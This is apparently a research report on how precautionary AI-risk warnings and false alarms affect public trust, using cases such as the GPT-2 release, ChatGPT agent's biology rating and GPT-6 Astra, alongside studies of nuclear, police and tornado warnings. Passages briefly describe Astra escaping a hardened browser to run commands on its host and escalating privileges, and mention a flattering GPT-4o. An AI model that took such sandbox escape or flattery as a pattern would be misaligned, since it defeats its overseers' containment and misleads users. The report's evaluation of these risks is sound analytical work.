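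*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who conceded that "we can't say for sure" whether the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm. Readers who saw only Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), would have missed that doubt, although the article said "might raise".

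### Did a laboratory trial show that the rating was a false alarm?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with real laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. A random half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They worked without instruction on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

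Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference small enough for chance to explain. Participants with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

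So few people finished that the trial could not settle much, although its result seems to contradict OpenAI. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for much higher completion rates, and experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

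Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

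The trial also differed from what OpenAI had warned about. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among the models tested. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 throughout and, for roughly the last two weeks, GPT-5, which OpenAI had given the same precautionary rating as ChatGPT agent. Conditions were favourable in some ways, as the laboratory was fully stocked and the models' safety filters were switched off. But the participants were mostly undergraduates working fixed hours for eight weeks, whereas OpenAI's experts had worried about a resourceful novice who persists. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. More alarming evidence came in December 2025, when the UK government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously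 out of their reach.

The trial suggests that AI models of mid-2025 were less useful to ordinary novices than the forecasters expected, but it does not show that OpenAI's rating was a false alarm. As with Claude Opus 4, even proof that the model was harmless would not show that OpenAI could have ruled out the danger at the time.

This makes a single precautionary classification almost impossible to refute, which benefits the developer. A long series is easier to judge. Suppose a developer says it cannot rule out a danger in 20 models, and later tests clear them all. If each model had independently had a 10% chance of being dangerous, the chance that all 20 were harmless would be only 12%. For 40 models it would be about 1.5%, and outsiders could fairly conclude that the developer demands too much proof of safety.

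### GPT-6 Astra

A precautionary warning can also prove right. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of its scale for cyberattack ability. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

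Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Its experts had watched the model break out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the host computer. Astra had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI issued the warning, ran the decisive tests and declared that it had been right. Outside tests only partly support the warning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, concludes that attackers could do meaningful damage to real systems with Astra. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and the definition of Critical requires something close to such an attack.

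The UK AI Security Institute later tried Astra on its hardest simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. A set-up error had given the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that the network was smaller than a real company's and had no security team watching it. The warning about Astra's ability seems to have been correct, though this is less certain than OpenAI's own verdict implies.

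A warning that is right about a model's abilities may still look like a false alarm to the public. OpenAI released Astra widely, with safeguards, on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). If no serious attack follows, OpenAI can credit the safeguards and sceptics can say the danger was never serious. Engineers and sceptics still disagree in this way about the Y2K bug.

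### The outcome people think they saw

Eiser and White propose that the public keeps a rough tally of hits and errors. If so, trust must respond to the outcomes people think they saw, because those are the only ones they can count. This is an inference from Eiser and White's account, not an experimental finding, but the cases show how far perceived outcomes can differ from actual ones.

| Case | Original claim | What the evidence supports | What a casual observer may conclude |
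|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | People might misuse systems like this | Little visible misuse of GPT-2, some misuse of later models | OpenAI called a harmless program too dangerous to release |
| Year 2000 problem | Unrepaired systems would fail | Real faults, with the need for so much repair in dispute | Nothing happened, so the money was wasted |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI could not rule out serious help to novices | Probably modest help to ordinary novices, with the worst case unresolved | OpenAI predicted bioterror, and a trial proved it wrong |
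| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability, then confirmed it | Strong ability, which outsiders have partly confirmed | OpenAI called its model critically dangerous and sold it anyway |

Suppose Ruth, the survey respondent, saw Semafor's headline in July 2025 and a headline about the null result seven months later. She would think OpenAI had raised a false alarm and trust it less for that. A biosecurity specialist who had read the system card and the trial report would not, so the two could trust the company differently without disagreeing about any fact.

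Whether a warning counts as unnecessary depends even more on the observer when nobody can check it. While Anthropic was still withholding Claude Mythos, Newport wrote in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that it was hard to tell how much better the model was at finding security flaws, because the company had kept it private. In such a case, people who already trust the developer can assume the warning is justified, while people who distrust it can assume the warning is hype.

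### Publishing in advance what would show a warning wrong

A developer could reduce these disputes by stating, when it publishes a warning, the model, the ability, the test, a deadline and the result that would show the warning to be wrong. This would prevent the developer from reinterpreting the warning later and critics from exaggerating what it claimed.

Hong and colleagues similarly registered their main measure before the participants began, and their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. Readers can therefore see that the null result came from the planned comparison and that the figure of 1.4 came later. Without that record, someone who wanted to alarm the public could have reported only the cell-growing task among people who attended regularly, where 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it.

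OpenAI has set some of its criteria in advance. In August 2019 it named some things that could change its plan to release the full GPT-2, including its partners' findings and malicious use of the version already out. Its *Preparedness Framework* now defines the High and Critical levels before the company tests a model against them. But the High level in biology depends on the word "meaningfully", and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice is meaningful.

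A numerical threshold for withdrawing the warning would be expensive to test. Suppose OpenAI had promised to withdraw the High rating unless AI at least doubled novices' success rate. If 6.6% succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling (with a one-sided test at the 5% level). That is more than three times the size of Hong and colleagues' trial. Their results also appeared seven months after the release of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 within three weeks of that release.

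The main objection is that developers would game the commitment. A developer that wanted to look farsighted could choose a test its model was sure to pass, and one that wanted to drop costly safeguards could test its model half-heartedly and report that the model had failed. Published tests also become less reliable over time, even when the developer is honest. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the material had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

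Critics could also object that an exact figure or date would be falsely precise. No one knows whether doubling a novice's chances is the right threshold for dangerous help. If the GPT-2 warning had carried a one-year deadline, it would have counted as a false alarm in February 2020, four years before OpenAI reported the influence operations.

The risk of gaming is a good reason to let an outside evaluator choose and hold the test, and to publish only the pass mark. This would also keep dangerous details from attackers. Outsiders need access to the test anyway to check a company's claims. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's safety claims, says that a claim to have met the company's own High security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

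Evaluators should also publish their forecasts before the results are known. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the UK institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its simulated network. That forecast was too reassuring, and people who first heard of it alongside the result could not hold the institute to it.

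False precision is harder to avoid, but a developer could state a range and allow a verdict of "undecided". If the pass mark is a doubling, the trial by Hong and colleagues should be judged "undecided", because its interval includes both no effect and a doubling. A deadline could then be a review date, when the developer would have to tell the public whether it still stood by the warning.

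## How people judge an organisation after one warning

Experiments since Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) only partly support his claim that trust is easier to lose than to gain, and in some of them a false alarm raised trust in the organisation that issued it. Slovic argued that people build trust slowly and that a single mistake can destroy it, which is a reason to expect an organisation to lose a lot of trust after a false alarm.

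These experiments were about nuclear plants, medicines, food additives, hospital work and the police. None was about AI, and in nearly all of them people responded to imagined events.

### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic (1998), in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, describes a survey in which participants read 45 news items about a fictitious nuclear power plant. They judged each item as though it were the only news they had heard, saying whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management and by how much. Some items came in opposite pairs, such as good and poor record keeping.

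Slovic originally reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, reanalysed all the answers. The published statistics suggest that there were 103 respondents. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news changed trust by −4.73 on average and good news by +3.07. Bad news had about one and a half times the effect of good news, which researchers call trust asymmetry.

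Individual items varied widely around the averages. The most damaging items included falsified records, a cover-up and a lie to the government, while people hardly minded if the plant gave nothing to local charities. The most reassuring item was that a local board had the authority to close the plant.

Slovic's explanation was that bad news gets more attention and usually comes as a definite incident, such as an accident or a lie. Good performance is harder to see; for example, a day of safe operation at a nuclear plant does not make the news.

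To test this, White and Eiser divided the 45 items into single events and general policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. Among single events, bad news had about twice the effect of good news (5.10 against 2.50). Among policies, the gap was much smaller (4.35 against 3.64). They then wrote 12 new items and used a scale from −3 to +3. Good and bad policies at a nuclear plant now had almost the same effect (1.69 and 1.68), but bad events still outweighed good ones (1.55 against 0.83).

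White and Eiser also set the new items in the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively than nuclear power. The asymmetry reversed there, with good news raising trust more than bad news lowered it. This reversal came from the policies. Eiser and White note that a single bad event still had more effect there than a single good one.

Most AI warnings are single events. Announcing one danger honestly is a good deed, but a single good deed seems to earn an organisation little trust in any industry. If the results carry over to AI, a developer would gain more trust by publishing a rule about when it will warn, and keeping to it, than by making any one announcement.

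The difference between the two industries fits a second explanation of trust asymmetry, that people accept news which agrees with what they already think and explain away the rest. Eiser and White describe an experiment on food additives in which bad news about colourings outweighed good news only among people who already disliked them. Good news about vitamins, which most people like, tended to have a larger effect than bad news. Eiser and two colleagues also surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier views strongly predicted their later ones.

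Trust in AI companies was fairly low in the 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues. On this account, developers are closer to nuclear managers than to drug makers, and bad news about them should affect trust more than good news does.

Trust asymmetry alone, however, cannot predict how a warning will affect trust in the organisation that gives it. Slovic's bad items described misconduct, whereas a warning describes a danger, and giving it may look like good conduct. People may also find a warning easier to believe than a reassurance. In an experiment by Siegrist and Cvetkovich, which Eiser and White summarise, people read that a food colouring was either safe or harmful, and on average they were more likely to trust the message that it was harmful.

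### The intuitive detection theorist model

Eiser and White call members of the public "intuitive detection theorists", because people seem to judge a hazard manager on discrimination ability, response bias and openness. Their model makes three predictions:

- Correct decisions, which are hits and all-clears, do more for trust than false alarms and misses.
- Decisions that assume danger, which are hits and false alarms, do more for trust than all-clears and misses.
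- Managers who are open about an event do better than managers who hide it.

An organisation that raises a false alarm has been wrong, but not incautious as it would have been if it had failed to warn of a real danger. The effect of a false alarm on trust therefore depends on how much people care about accuracy compared with caution and openness.

Caution should affect trust because people read it as a sign of concern for their safety. An operator who shuts down a reactor that has no fault, for example, has put the neighbours' safety before electricity sales. Eiser and White expect people to suspect that a company that profits from a risky product leans away from caution, which is one reason a developer's motive matters so much. They do not expect the public to prefer caution in every setting. For example, they think the seriousness of the crime probably affects whether people would lose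 more trust in a magistrate who freed a guilty person or in one who jailed an innocent person.

### The nuclear plant experiment

Eiser and White tested the model by again using an imaginary nuclear plant. They wrote one event for each of the four outcomes, in a disclosed and a hidden version, for a total of eight. Participants (64, judging by the statistics) said how each event would change their trust in the plant's managers. All eight were single events rather than policies, because the earlier work had shown that policies affect trust differently.

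In the disclosed false alarm, managers shut the plant down and warned local residents, but the warning system turned out to be faulty. In the hidden false alarm, staff evacuated and stopped operations over a suspected fire, and managers did not tell local residents because there had been no fire. In the disclosed miss, managers admitted in a press statement that they had wrongly ignored signs of corrosion in a storage tank, which then leaked toxic material.

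The table gives the average change in trust for each half of the events.

| Quality | Events that showed it | Events that did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Disclosed: +0.22 | Hidden: −0.80 | 1.02 |
| Caution | Hits and false alarms: +0.37 | All-clears and misses: about −0.95 | 1.32 |
| Correctness | Hits and all-clears: −0.19 | False alarms and misses: −0.39 | 0.20 (not significant) |

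This report gives −0.95 where Eiser and White's working paper prints −1.96, because the printed figure cannot be right. The three rows divide the same eight events in different ways, so the midpoint between the two averages must be the same in every row. It is −0.29 for openness and for correctness, but −1.96 would make it −0.80 for caution. The true figure must be close to −0.95, and the printed one is probably a slip for −0.96. The direction of the effect is not in doubt. *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006), the published account of two such experiments, also found that people trusted cautious managers more.

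So openness and caution mattered a good deal, and correctness hardly mattered. The sample was small, but large enough to reveal a large effect of correctness. The published statistics give a 95% interval for that effect of about −0.04 to 0.44, and even 0.44 is less than half the effect of openness.

Correctness had a small average effect because people cared about it when managers had treated the plant as safe, but seem not to have rewarded it when managers had raised the alarm. Among managers who had raised the alarm, those who were wrong did better on trust. The disclosed false alarm raised trust more than the disclosed hit did, and the hidden false alarm did not lower trust, although the hidden hit did. Correct decisions still led by 0.20 overall, so all-clears must have scored more than 0.40 above misses.

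One possible reason people trust a manager less after a correct warning is that they learn the plant really was in danger, whereas after a false alarm they learn that it was not. Slovic's survey offers some support for this explanation. News that the plant had brought a serious accident under control was among the items that lowered trust, although controlling accidents is part of a manager's job. If people react to AI in the same way, a developer whose warning comes true may get little credit for foresight, because the same news shows that it has built something dangerous.

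The hidden miss damaged trust by far the most. People were much more forgiving of the disclosed miss, even though it involved a toxic leak. Eiser and White conclude that trust collapses in the way Slovic described mainly when managers cover up a mistake.

The experiment used only one event for each combination, so a detail of the wording could have produced part of the result. The clearest example is the disclosed false alarm, in which the managers gave a warning and also stopped the plant, which loses money. Participants may have rewarded the shutdown more than the announcement. Eiser and White report much the same pattern for travel vaccinations, computer viruses and the licensing of new medicines. This makes an accident of wording less likely, but it does not separate the effect of announcing a danger from the effect of acting on it.

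### Seven studies together

*The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (White and Johnson, 2010) combined three experiments and four surveys by two research teams. Discrimination ability, response bias and openness each helped explain trust, and together they explained 43% of the variation in it on average. The results varied little by hazard, method or team.

This is better evidence than any single experiment, and it shows that discrimination ability matters. The near-zero effect of correctness in the nuclear experiment was not typical, so an organisation can't conclude from that experiment that the public will never care whether it is right.

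White and Johnson also looked for interactions, cases where the effect of one quality depends on another. The interactions they found were weak and contradicted one another from study to study. If the three effects in the table simply add up, a disclosed false alarm should raise trust by 0.78, because the trust gained through caution and openness far outweighs the trust lost through error. A disclosed hit should raise it by 0.98. A false alarm can raise trust more than a hit only if being wrong helps those who assumed danger, which would be an interaction. The claim that an openly admitted false alarm raises trust is therefore fairly well supported, but there is much weaker support for the claim that it raises trust more than a hit.

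A disclosed false alarm would also still raise trust if errors were penalised more heavily. With the other figures unchanged, the gain would disappear only if correctness made a difference of at least 1.76 points, which is more than either caution or openness makes.

The 43% figure needs some caution because four of the seven studies were surveys. A survey can show that people who trust a manager also think the manager open and competent, but not which belief came first. Eiser and White raise this problem about earlier surveys of trust. Someone who already likes a company may rate it highly on everything.

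### When the false alarm itself kills

A needless shutdown at a nuclear plant costs money and frightens people nearby. Eiser and White doubted that people would forgive a false alarm as readily if it killed someone, and they planned to study police officers who must decide whether to shoot a suspected suicide bomber. In that situation, shooting an unarmed suspect is a false alarm, and failing to shoot an armed one is a miss.

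In *The police officer's terrorist dilemma*, White, Cohrs and Göritz (2007) presented 1,153 members of the public with cases in which a police officer had to decide whether to shoot a suspected terrorist. They varied whether the suspect was armed, whether the officer fired and how serious the consequences were. In the more serious versions, an armed suspect had a bomb rather than a knife, and an officer who shot an unarmed suspect also shot a child standing nearby.

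People trusted officers more when their decision was correct, and more when they shot than when they held fire. The preference for shooting varied with the severity of the outcome, which suggests that people were weighing the error of shooting wrongly against the error of holding fire wrongly, rather than simply approving of shooting.

The effect of the same error on trust also varied from person to person. White and colleagues measured right-wing authoritarianism, a set of attitudes that includes support for a tough stance on terrorism. High scorers still gave a positive rating to police who had mistakenly shot an unarmed suspect, and low scorers did not lose trust in police who had failed to stop a minor attack, even though it had killed civilians.

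Needless AI warnings usually waste money and time, so they resemble the shutdown more than the shooting. But if a developer held back a model that could have helped doctors, and the danger proved imaginary, some patients' health would have suffered because of its caution. The police study gives little reason to think those patients would trust the developer more for having been careful. It also suggests that a single false alarm could divide the public, with people who want AI to advance quickly and people who want it slowed down drawing opposite lessons from it.

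### What silence costs

In the nuclear experiment, disclosure raised trust by 0.22 on average, while concealment lowered it by 0.80. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, found the same imbalance in an experimental survey of 393 student nurses about how managers communicate the risks of the job. Open communication raised the nurses' trust in the managers, but a lack of communication lowered it by more.

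An organisation that discloses a danger may therefore gain less trust by being open than it would have lost by being caught hiding it. Participants in the nuclear experiment always learned about the hidden events, because the researchers told them. Outside an experiment, concealment reduces trust only if somebody discovers it. A developer has much less reason to fear that loss if it expects to keep the secret, and more reason if its employees may resign in public or an outside evaluator also tests its models.

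Conchie and Burns then gave the nurses further news about risk. Bad news lowered trust among nurses whose trust was already low, and good news raised it only among those whose trust was already high. Openness at the start may therefore protect an organisation when worse news arrives later. The effects were weaker on what the nurses were prepared to do based on their trust. The food additive and Chernobyl studies also found that earlier attitudes shaped the response to new information.

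An early, frank warning from an AI developer could make the public more forgiving of a later accident. But if people distrust the developer from the start, good news may have no effect on their trust, and each piece of bad news may lower it further.

### Which AI warnings resemble an open false alarm?

These experiments differ greatly from a real AI warning. Most participants were predicting their own reactions to a fictitious organisation, with nothing at stake, and people may be poor judges of how they would respond to real news. The modest change after Chernobyl is weak evidence that real events can move opinion less than one would guess, although that survey measured attitudes to nuclear power, not trust in its managers. The nuclear experiments were also small, unlike the studies of policing and nursing.

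In their experiments, Eiser and White also measured responses only to single incidents, not to a series. They say that people may tolerate one false alarm but not several in a row.

The hardest difference to get round is that the researchers told participants what had really happened. Everyone who read about the nuclear false alarm knew that the warning system was faulty. With AI, often nobody can say whether a warning was right. *Public perception of risk* (Eiser, 2004), a report for the UK government's Foresight programme, suggests a general reason. People learn whether something is dangerous by trying it, so those who avoid it never find out whether their fear was justified. A developer that never releases a model will not learn what the public would have done with it, so it could not admit a false alarm even if it wanted to.

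The managers in the disclosed false alarm acted on the danger at their own expense, told the people at risk, found that there was no danger, and let everyone know. Few AI warnings meet all four conditions.

The GPT-2 release comes closest to the story that Eiser and White's participants judged, in which the nuclear managers' warning ended with a broken sensor. OpenAI held back the full model and explained why, but it presented the eventual release as the last stage of a plan and never said that its original fear had been mistaken. People who remember the episode as a publicity stunt are therefore judging something different from what the participants judged.

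The precautionary ratings of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are less similar to the events in the experiments. Both companies showed openness and some caution by telling the public about the possible danger and adding safeguards. But they also released the models, which is more like warning the neighbours and keeping the reactor running. Neither company claimed that the danger was real, so neither has had an alarm to withdraw. The experiments included no event of this kind, so they don't directly show how people would react to one.

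The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction is unlike any of the eight events. It did not mention a specific model or test, its signatories did not stop work, and no foreseeable result could show that it had been a false alarm. Any effect it had on trust in the companies must have arisen differently from the effect of the nuclear shutdown.

Other AI cases match different events in the experiment. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a disclosed miss, a kind of event that reduced trust in the nuclear managers far less than a hidden miss did. OpenAI's announcements about Astra are closer to a disclosed hit. The UK institute's report on jailbreaks was also a disclosed hit, but the nuclear managers ran the plant they warned about, whereas the institute was reporting on other organisations' models, so it could get credit for the warning while the developers were held responsible for the danger.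 None of the experiments examined this difference.

If a developer delayed a model because of a specific danger, tested it properly and found that the danger was not there, it could openly admit the false alarm and say that the delay had been unnecessary. Evidence from nuclear plants suggests that this admission would raise trust the first time. Companies may still be reluctant, because customers and investors would learn that the delay had cost them money for nothing.

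## What repeated false alarms do

An organisation that openly admits a false alarm may gain trust, but Eiser and White suggest that people may not tolerate several in a row. The cry-wolf effect is a fall in belief or response after repeated false alarms. Laboratory studies have found this effect, though it was modest for weather forecasts. Results outside the laboratory conflict. One survey found that people in counties with many false tornado warnings were less likely to take shelter, but a larger survey did not find this.

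All of this evidence comes from other hazards: electric shocks, cockpit alarms, frost, hurricanes, tornadoes and a pandemic.

### Trust, belief and action

Researchers who study the cry-wolf effect often do not distinguish between trust in the source, belief in the next warning, and protective action such as taking shelter or leaving.

Whether people evacuate before a storm doesn't depend only on whether they believe official warnings. A woman on the coast may think her governor exaggerates every storm and still drive inland because the television map shows this one heading for her street, while a neighbour who believes the warning may stay because he has nowhere to go.

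People can also still feel afraid after they stop trusting an alarm. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town in Washington state that had repeated false evacuation alarms. One resident said she would still have felt a rush of panic at another alarm, but would have waited to find out whether it was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore". The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody followed him. These are two people's accounts, without a count of how many residents left.

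### Alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with electric shocks in experiments he reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In one experiment, three warnings came before the shock was due, and people had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz treated fear and protective behaviour as different outcomes, and he put people under time pressure in his next experiment to separate the two. His subjects expected a real shock, so their reactions are more convincing than guesses about an imaginary nuclear plant.

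In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while cockpit alarms interrupted them. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. People in such experiments answer alarms in proportion to how likely they think a real danger is, according to the review in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). That is a poor strategy when missing a real danger could do great harm. Someone who answers a quarter of the alarms because a quarter are true, and who cannot tell which ones are true, will ignore three-quarters of the true ones.

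The closest laboratory test for public warnings is *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015). Students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of virtual money and an unsalted frost cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. The researchers varied how likely frost had to be before a computer advised the students to salt. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the detailed results.

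| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | False alarms | Frosts missed, of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students agreed with the advice only as often as others who never saw it.

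Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but compliance did not always rise with it. Students whose advice recommended action least often trusted the forecasts most and followed the advice least, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 frosts. The effects were small. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed weather warnings. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

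Giving students the probability of frost each night had a larger effect. With the threshold at 20%, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, but that difference could be due to chance.

The experiment provides little evidence about large changes in reliability, because the share of false alarms ranged only from 53% to 68%. It also didn't test people who were in danger.

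### Hurricanes and tornadoes

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports a survey that Dow and Susan Cutter conducted soon after the second storm, covering 271 residents of two South Carolina resorts. The survey found that 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, so the first false alarm did not stop people from leaving a few weeks later. However, Fran was the stronger storm, and more people might have left for it if Bertha had never happened.

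Dow and Cutter asked residents what they would do in the next storm. Most of those who planned to stay thought their homes were safe, and only a few mentioned false alarms. But fewer than 2% of those who answered "it depends" said it would depend on an official order, and Dow reports a significant loss of credibility for government officials. She had no measurement from before the storms, so their credibility may already have been low. If she is right, residents lost trust in officials but kept responding to storms, because they could check the storm's path themselves on television.

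Tornado warnings allow a harder test, since about three in four of them are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries in American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 with the share of false warnings in each area. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. This evidence is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people ignored warnings.

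They also found that false alarms added about as many casualties as longer notice of a tornado prevented. They concluded that the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, could not save lives simply by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. This is an attempt to estimate the harm from lost trust using real deaths, whereas the earlier worked example used an invented figure.

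For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of counties that had recently had a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked what they had done. The survey covered 17 events between 2008 and 2010. In counties where the share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had sheltered rather than done nothing were about 39% lower.

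People had little idea what share of local weather warnings were false alarms. About 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of frequency from 1 to 10, although most areas had a false alarm rate above 50%. After Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors, the actual rate did not predict people's estimates of it, and those estimates did not predict whether people acted on warnings. Trust in local weather forecasters was slightly lower where false alarms were common, but trust had almost no correlation with sheltering (0.02).

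Lim and colleagues got a different result in four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016. People again underestimated the false alarm rate, putting it at 39% on average when the true average for their counties was about 87%. But this time the actual rate had no clear relation to whether people had taken protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

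Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% said false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they became more critical of those warnings, and respondents could agree with both statements.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence from outside the laboratory that warning errors reduce trust. In a large regional survey, people who thought the warning system inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Records of past warnings and tornadoes partly explained who thought the system inaccurate. Missed tornadoes reduced trust, as false alarms did, so an agency that warns less often to protect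 its reputation may still lose trust.

### Why the weather studies disagree

Some of the conflict disappears when trust and action are considered separately. Residents can keep evacuating, as Dow found, even if errors reduce trust, as Ripberger and colleagues found. The two tornado surveys are harder to reconcile because both compared the actual false alarm rate with what people said they had done.

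One difference is that Trainor and colleagues called people within about a month of a particular storm, while Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado, which people may have remembered less well. Another is that Lim and colleagues had little variation in false alarm rates to compare. Most of their counties had very high rates, and about 30% of respondents lived where every tornado warning in five years had been false. If people throughout the region had already discounted warnings, comparing its counties would not show this.

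But the earlier survey's 804 interviews covered only 17 events. Everyone interviewed about the same event lived in the same county and so had the same false alarm rate. The survey therefore compared at most 17 different rates, and a few unusual counties could have produced the result. The 11% response rate is another weakness. Counties with many false alarms may also have weaker tornadoes, in which case sheltering less often could be sensible. This is less of a problem for Simmons and Sutter, because they held other features of the tornadoes constant.

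What people count as a false alarm probably matters too. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few said there was no such thing with tornadoes. Hurricanes Bertha and Fran missed Myrtle Beach but devastated the neighbouring state, so residents could easily see why the governor had been worried. They would have no such reason to excuse a siren that went off without cause. Breznitz devoted a chapter of his book to whether explaining the causes of false alarms could restore credibility, and the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that transparency can reduce scepticism.

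Repeated false alarms probably cause a modest loss of trust in the organisations that issue them. They may also make people less likely to act on later warnings, but this is less certain and probably depends on how easily people can protect themselves and whether they can check the danger independently.

### How much should five false alarms matter?

How repeated false alarms affect trust depends partly on what people expected beforehand. Suppose Ruth, the survey respondent from earlier, starts out viewing a developer's warnings as if she had already seen ten and eight had been true. Statisticians write this as a Beta(8, 2) prior, where the two numbers are the imagined true and false cases. She therefore expects the next warning to be true with 80% probability.

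Each false alarm adds one to the count of false cases. Her expectation falls to 8/11 (73%) after the first, then to 67%, 62% and 57%, and reaches 8/15 (about 53%) after the fifth.

Her colleague Omar hears the same five warnings, but the developer told him at the start that only one in ten would be true. If he accepts that figure, he expects five warnings in a row to be false 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), so the run gives him no reason to trust the developer less. If he instead began by thinking there was a 10% chance that the warnings would never come true, the five false alarms raise that only to 16%. It would take about 20 in a row to bring it near 50%.

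The effect of false alarms depends on how firm the first impression is, as well as how favourable. If Ruth's 80% carried as much weight as a hundred past cases, five false alarms would lower it only to 76%, but if it carried as much weight as one, they would lower it to 13%. Most people have little experience of AI developers' warnings, so their opinions could change quickly.

People's belief in warnings can also fall a long way before they should stop acting on them. If protecting herself is a fiftieth as bad for Ruth as the harm it would prevent, she should act whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. If she starts out at 80%, it would take 390 false alarms in a row to reach that level. If protecting herself is 60% as bad as the harm, she should stop after the fourth false alarm. This may be one reason people still shelter from tornadoes, since sheltering usually takes a few minutes.

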